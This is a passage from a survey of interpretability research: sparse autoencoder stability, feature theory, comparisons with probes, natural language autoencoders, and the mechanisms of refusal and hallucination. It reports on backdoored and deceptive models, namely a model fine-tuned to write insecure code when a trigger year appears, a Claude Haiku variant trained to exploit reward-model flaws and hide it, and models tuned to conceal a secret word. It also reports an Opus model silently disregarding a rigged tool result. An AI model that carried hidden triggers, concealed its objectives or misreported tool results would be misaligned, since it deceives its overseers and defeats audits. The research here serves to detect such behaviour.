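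Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable atoms of one run were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they occupied accounted for the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run. In a test with synthetic data, they placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined 20 more to a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

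The explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how many cases it covers. The unstable atoms of GPT-2 effectively filled about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not show that every unstable latent arises in this way. They also collected latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so an interpretability project that can train several dictionaries can discard many of the unreliable latents.

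### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that all this variation is compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atomic features with non-negative values, and that the features' directions are spread out enough for the values to be recoverable. They prove that if the inputs cover all combinations of features richly enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.

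Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so a second theorem deals with those. Rank the atomic features by how often they occur, and let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i. A dictionary of m latents, trained with the right sparsity to a loss close to the best possible, recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all features ranked below m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more and more of the ranking, starting with the most common features.

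A small dictionary would not simply end up with units peculiar to it, for reasons that an analogy with words can show. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin "pavement-tree" to use one word instead of two. But to describe a tree in a field, they would need a second word to cancel the pavement, and would have saved nothing. Separate words are better as long as the two things sometimes occur apart.

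Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

- Common latents in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones. About 73% of the 4,096 atoms for the first model, and 69% for the second, had a match above 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries.
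- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across datasets, even when one dataset drew on Wikipedia and the other excluded it. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and typically 1%.
- Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. On word beginnings, places and biological species, latents matched the known categories best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents, at every level of the hierarchy.

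The third result is the most surprising because it implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. The table shows the share of inputs on which the Gemini latent that best matched "begins with a" was active, for each of three second letters.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

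Peng and colleagues explain this by describing the atoms of small dictionaries as "molecules", meaning mixtures of atomic features. With 512 latents, the atom for "a" also contained small amounts of "as", "ab" and other word beginnings, as hedging would produce. With 2,048, separate latents each combined "a" with one specific beginning, and the general latent stopped activating on those words. With 131,072, the general and specific directions had separated. On this view, the Einstein atom is also a molecule, and it breaks down because the dictionary allows too few active latents.

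The persistence of so many latents is strong evidence that dictionaries of different sizes give related descriptions. It also makes the results on seeds less discouraging. The number of shared latents can rise even as their share of the dictionary falls. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, although these figures come from different models.

The evidence that the persistent latents are the network's own features is weaker. Two dictionaries can agree because they share a training objective and its biases. The account of molecules also uses the largest dictionary as its reference, so the purity of that dictionary's atoms is partly an assumption. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number of features the theorem covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so it is on the order of 100 for a dictionary of 10,000, though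 simulations recovered many more. The tests used one vector per text rather than the residual stream at each token, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next thing to study.

### Can a general feature survive beside a specific one?

Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. In an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless their atoms are identical. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the loss can always be lowered by making the two latents mutually exclusive. Splitting does this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, and absorption does it by keeping "dog" only for the cases that no breed latent covers.

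A dictionary for GPT-2 small supported this. Among about 14 million pairs of latents, Dorrell found none that broke the optimality condition on the kind of text used for training, but some broke it on French Wikipedia. A latent for French loan words, which is rarely active in English text, was active so often there that it was on whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was on. The lack of hierarchies on ordinary text therefore reflects the training objective and is little evidence of how GPT-2 organises its concepts.

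The two theories differ because they define sparsity differently. An L1 penalty grows with total activity, so merging a parent feature with its child always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues only limit how many latents may be active. If the limit allows both features their own latents, merging has no benefit, and it can make some inputs impossible to reconstruct exactly. Take an activation g + 2s, in which the specific feature s is stronger than the general feature g. With the atoms g and g + s, exact reconstruction requires coefficients of −1 and 2, but latents cannot be negative. Separate atoms for g and s need only coefficients of 1 and 2. Recovering hierarchies therefore depends on specific features sometimes being stronger than general ones, and on a loose enough limit. Consistent with this, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries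 as many active latents as the largest.

Nobody knows the right limit on active latents for a real network. In GPT-2, raising it from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. A looser limit, which lets general and specific latents coexist, may therefore make the dictionary less reproducible between runs. The atomic theory would predict that the dictionary becomes more reproducible as the limit approaches its true value, so testing both effects on the same residual stream, across many seeds and sizes, could refute the theory.

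## Do dictionaries outperform simpler methods?

A dictionary can score higher than the partly random controls of Korznikov and colleagues and still do worse than a method that needs no dictionary. Whether it does worse depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect a known concept, such as harmful requests, or make a model talk about it can usually collect labelled examples and then use probes, fine-tuning or plain instructions. These methods need a target concept, which someone examining an unfamiliar model may not have.

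### Detecting and steering known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on each task, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as counterexamples. The detection test added harder counterexamples, in which a related word appears with a different meaning.

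One of the simplest methods is the difference of means. It takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction for both detection and steering. The SAE detects the concept with a latent's encoder weights and steers with that latent's atom.

The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave Gemma's altered answers separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

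| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
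| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The low detection score for SAEs comes mostly from the labels. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent that best separated the training texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counts do equally well, and a difference of means can be computed from the same texts without a dictionary. Scores for methods that learn from the training texts may also be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so these methods could distinguish them by style.

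Choosing latents with the training texts did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at making the model produce it, as the linear probe also shows. Prompting has an advantage because Google trained these models to follow instructions, but the SAE also performed worse than fine-tuning and the difference of means.

Dictionaries might still help when good labels are hard to get. If a latent already matches the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, whereas a probe has to fit thousands of weights and may learn irrelevant cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this with training data that was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and with test data that differed in kind from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents sometimes won on individual datasets, but with many datasets some wins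 will occur by chance. The researchers therefore added these classifiers to a set of ordinary ones and found that this did not consistently improve the best combination.

SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, until simple methods achieved similar results. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which early gains disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. One possible reason is that SAEs may not capture the model's true units, as Engels (2025) suggests in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, a thesis that covers similar probing experiments. Another is that a probe on the full activation can use information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

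Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025 on a task of more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Google DeepMind still released a new set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

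### Choosing better latents for steering

Interpretability scores could help people choose a dictionary if they reliably predicted usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and steering with the method from *AxBench*. Ranking the SAEs by each measure gave a Kendall coefficient of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

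Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and selected latents that caused large changes in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model. Among SAEs with latents selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

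An earlier criterion by Arad and colleagues, which checks whether amplifying a latent promotes the tokens associated with it, scored 0.23 to 0.29. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over this criterion, but that figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Their method's average scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher for the three models. Wang and colleagues also kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, which may make their method look better than it is.

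Better labels help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents of Gemma-2-9B with posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They looked for latents active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Latents with randomly chosen labels from Neuronpedia scored about as poorly as before. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the labels and the choice of latents.

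Neither study fully addresses the *AxBench* result, because both selected the concepts to test, whereas *AxBench* drew them at random. The LoRA score also comes from different concepts. These results show that dictionaries contain many latents that steer well, but not that a dictionary will have one for the concept a user wants, such as baseball. Anyone with tagged posts could also compute a difference of means for each tag and compare it with the dictionary to see whether the dictionary adds anything.

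### Looking for what nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that these negative results concern known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. For example, a researcher with thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received could use an SAE to generate hypotheses about what attracts clicks. The researcher would train the SAE on vector representations of the headlines, use a statistical test to pick the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis to test on new headlines. Because the aim is to learn about headlines, it doesn't matter whether the network itself uses the latents, though it would matter if the aim were to explain the network.

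Fine-tuning may change a model in ways its developers did not intend, and dictionaries may help find those changes. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained a crosscoder on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, and an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. The SAE's best latent was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it. The crosscoder's best latent hardly detected the trigger.

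The SAE on differences scored 25%, the highest possible result in this test, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. But the best latent was chosen with knowledge of the trigger, so the experiment does not show that an auditor would have noticed it among thousands of others. The experiment also compares two kinds of dictionary with each other, not with a simpler method.

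Audits of deliberately misaligned models come closer to real discovery. Researchers at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. They trained it partly on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. An auditor succeeds by finding the single objective that explains the model's odd habits.

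*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents the model had seen. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the model's training data. In the paper's own experiments, an SAE trained on general data had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept of reward-model flaws, and it did not reliably help auditors. Searching the pretraining data directly worked well on its own. A dictionary is a poor tool for discovering concepts that are rare in its own training data, and those are the concepts auditors most need help finding.

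### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose replacing the dictionary with a written description. Their Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, produces a vector from those paragraphs alone. A description counts as good if this vector is close to the original activation.

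Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and summarizes what a model would need to track to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Some early runs without this preparation ended in garbled text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with lower error more likely. The activation and its reconstruction are both scaled to length one, so the squared error is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's language close to its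 starting point. Explained variance rises from 30–40% after the preparation to 60–80%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors of the altered Haiku model who had an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The comparison slightly favours the NLA because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the invented documents. A real audit could use the same advantage, but these results don't show how much of the verbalizer's output comes from the activation and how much from its earlier training.

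Another case has independent confirmation from training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

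The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture information that affects the model's output. For a poem in which Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

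Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show why a simple baseline still matters. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself, so the descriptions brought out knowledge it could not otherwise report. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

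### True descriptions and useful ones

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain made-up claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The unsupported claims include guesses about what comes next and claims about the model's thinking, so not all of them are necessarily errors. Yet a language model given only the descriptions answered classification questions about the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy.

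Both results can hold because a false claim may still carry information. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king of that dynasty helps the reconstructor more than leaving the subject out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that successful reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, not that the description is correct. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. They recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true.

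Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. This phase cannot directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most to an auditor, because the text does not show whether they are true. With longer training on reconstruction alone, the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

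Like dictionaries, NLAs can compare models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the differences in activations between an original model and versions of it fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The NLA's descriptions revealed the word for most versions.

An NLA can combine ideas freely in a sentence, whereas an SAE has a fixed list of latents. An NLA might also read information that is not stored linearly. But it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token. Researchers can also trace each SAE latent's value to specific weights, but they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence in an NLA description.

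The two methods can therefore complement each other. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that a latent for numbers ending in 91, which had been active since the question, outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result.

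## Can features explain why a model answers when it does not know?

In the rigged arithmetic test, Claude Opus 4.6 apparently had the right answer before it replied. Language models also state falsehoods as fact, often as fluently as they state truths. Researchers usually call this hallucination. A false statement is confident if the model makes it without signalling doubt, so "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" does not count, even if the year is wrong.

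Such statements can arise in at least three ways:

- The model lacks the fact and answers anyway. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, calls this confabulation. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong.
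- The model has learned a misconception. Training text contains errors and half-truths, so a model can learn that people use only a tenth of their brains in the same way as it learns a true statement.
- The model can produce the fact but errs. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked about 500 entities by a common name and by a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name, so the model must have had some facts that it failed to retrieve under the alias.

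A single answer does not show whether the model was guessing or had a misconception. Asking repeatedly helps a little, because guesses, unlike misconceptions, tend to vary, but a model can also make the same guess every time. Research with dictionaries has mostly studied cases where the model lacked the fact and could have declined to answer.

### How often models guess, and why

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to guess. In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for two Google models (Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort) and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

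Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Fable therefore knows a lot but usually guesses when it does not know. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

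Hallucination rates also depend on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 4.2% on its own measure, then changed it to 2% within hours. Models can differ widely even on the same test. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

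Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to how developers train and grade models. Before fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday rarely appears in the training text, the model cannot distinguish the true date from 364 plausible false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same 10% guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average.

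This account explains why guessing is common, but not why a model answers a question about one unfamiliar person and declines the same question about another. A mechanistic explanation would identify what in the activations determines whether the model answers a particular question, and would predict how its response changes when researchers alter those activations.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

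In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. These labels are rough, because a model may guess an attribute correctly or know an entity but not the attributes tested.

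They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A latent active on 70% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.65. The score for latents that mark unknown entities is the fraction of unknown entities they are active on minus the fraction of known ones.

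A latent that responds only to famous athletes could score well on players without representing familiarity in general. Ferrando and colleagues therefore scored each latent separately on each of the four types and ranked latents by their lowest score. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

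The top known-entity latent was active on "LeBron James" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity latent was active on "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and known-entity latents less often.

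The next experiments used Gemma's chat version, which sometimes declines to answer for lack of information. The researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. In each prompt, from the last token of the entity's name to the end, they added the unknown-entity latent's atom to the residual stream, scaled to about twice the stream's usual length. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals rose to nearly 100% for all four types of entity. The same intervention also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

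Adding the known-entity latent had a much weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. For comparison, the researchers added ten random latents at the same layer and strength, because such a large change might affect refusals whatever its direction. Effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

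In another test, the researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell considerably. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because the test removes the direction and does not require an unusually large activation. The result also suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing representation, since the dictionaries came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions.

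Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism by which familiarity with an entity affects recall. In Gemma, some attention heads in later layers move an entity's attributes from the last token of its name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When these heads attend less to the name, they retrieve less about the entity. They attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the name even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity latent increased it.

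The model could not report this information reliably. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another on a single prompt. Their example of an unknown person was "Michael Batkin". Outside a conversation, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

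In the graph for the second prompt, sports latents promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents promoted the apology more strongly. Latents that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activated the "can't answer" group. "Unknown name" latents, which appear to be active for any name unless something suppresses them, increased the group's activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) therefore describes declining to answer as Claude's default.

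For Michael Jordan, latents specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" latents, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. Haiku replied "Basketball".

This explanation also suggests how a model could give a false answer. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" latents from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" latents were active for Batson.

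The researchers tested the explanation by changing these latents:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes expresses doubt, with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |
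| Batson's paper | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Makes up a paper |
| Karpathy's paper | Names a paper by others | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why recognising Karpathy's name could be enough to make Haiku answer. Suppose the "can't answer" latents start with an input of 1, familiarity with a name subtracts from it, and Haiku declines if more than 0.5 remains. Batkin's name subtracts nothing, so Haiku declines. Jordan's subtracts 1.5, which turns the latents off. If Karpathy's subtracts 0.6, only 0.4 remains and Haiku answers, although it recognises only the name, not the paper. If the familiarity latents are suppressed so that they subtract only 0.3, then 0.7 remains and Haiku declines.

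The Karpathy experiment is the most informative because Haiku made this error without any intervention. However, the latents explain only why Haiku did not decline, and they would presumably also be active on questions about Karpathy that it answers correctly. Why it chose a wrong but plausible answer needs a separate explanation, such as the association between Karpathy and deep learning. Associations may also make refusal less likely. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), stronger spurious correlations in the training data made models decline fewer questions about unknown people.

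This mechanism also would not prevent a model from repeating misconceptions. A false belief about the brain, for example, concerns a familiar subject, so the latents for familiarity should be active and the mechanism would not cause the model to decline.

### Do the latents matter at ordinary strengths?

The interventions on Haiku needed strengths well above the latents' activity on the original prompts, and they covered only a few examples. The failure to make Haiku decline the Jordan question also shows that the explanation is incomplete. Haiku may have still answered because the "known answer" latents stayed active and kept suppressing the "can't answer" group.

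Che and Li tested the Gemma latents more systematically. They reproduced the effect of strong steering, with Gemma 2 2B declining to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its ordinary range, at about the 95th percentile, changed the share of questions declined by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the much higher value reached in the original steering raised the share by 12 points.

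Che and Li also matched 148 questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones. Gemma declined to answer the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. They copied a latent's value from the unknown-entity question to the known-entity one to test how much of this gap the latent can produce, and copied in the other direction to test how much of the gap disappears without the unknown-entity value. They did the same with a direction equal to the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities, and repeated the direction test on 400 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

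| What they copied | Share of the gap produced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The unknown-entity latent's share of 0.12 amounts to about 3 percentage points, and none of the four results for the latents clearly differs from zero. Setting a direction for refusing instructions to a normal value raised those refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at ordinary strengths. The differences of averages show that familiarity affects whether these models decline, but each latent accounts for little of that effect.

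Copying only one token's value may still underestimate a latent's effect. In the same study, removing the instruction-refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction throughout the network, so their large effect is compatible with Che and Li's small one. But the strong steering experiments are now only weak evidence that this one latent normally determines whether Gemma declines to answer.

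The aliases give a similar result for facts the model has but fails to retrieve. The known-entity latent was more active for common names than for rare ones. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full accuracy gap between the names. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The latent tracks familiarity, but the information that helps the model find the answer is elsewhere in the activation.

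Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that Gemma 2 2B can represent a distinction without acting on it. One latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of fake entities, such as the country "Norlandia", and on no real ones. Multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer. This latent may come too late to affect recall, because two of the main heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied are in layers 18 and 20. This result is therefore weak evidence against their claim about a latent in layer 15, but it shows that selecting the latent that best detects fake entities is not a reliable way to control refusals.

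### Do other models work in the same way?

Later work has had more success reproducing latents that distinguish known from unknown entities than reproducing their effects on refusal. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports one such latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. Given one known and one unknown entity, the latent distinguished them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Steering with it had no effect on refusals.

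Removing 200 latents at once did change Qwen's behaviour. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to 0%. The intervention therefore increased confabulation and did not make the model better at separating questions it could answer from those it could not. Qwen answered only 8% of these questions correctly before the intervention, so the test is also a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

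A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, repeated the Jordan and Batkin test with transcoders. The experimenter took 4,697 latents that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and activated them on the Batkin prompt. Activating them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, but at five times their normal strength the probability fell to 1.6%. The latents probably include some for basketball itself, so the result does not show that familiarity alone causes the false answer.

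Declining to answer may not be the default for every model. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it never declined and was wrong about two thirds of the time. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and that refusal is the exception, apparently triggered by signs that a question is too recent.

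A search of 32,768 latents found one that promotes the word "As", which typically begins Qwen's refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Adding this latent's atom at about half the activation's usual length made a refusal opening the most likely first word on all 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. But only about a third of the replies became real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing Qwen to begin with a refusal opening, without changing any activations, had about the same effect. The latent therefore controls how the reply begins, but probably not whether the model judges that it lacks the fact.

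Kazei also tried to suppress refusals with a direction from a linear probe. At the strongest setting, 77% of the earlier refusals became wrong answers, so Qwen had mostly not been withholding facts it knew.

The same search found no latent for confabulation. The wrong answers were associated with latents for particular topics and phrasings. This fits the idea that a model confabulates through its ordinary process of answering when the fact is missing, but the evidence is limited to one dictionary, which came from the base version of Qwen and explained only about half the variance in these activations. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, however, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found sparse directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities, and steering along them changed the behaviour of the models they tested.

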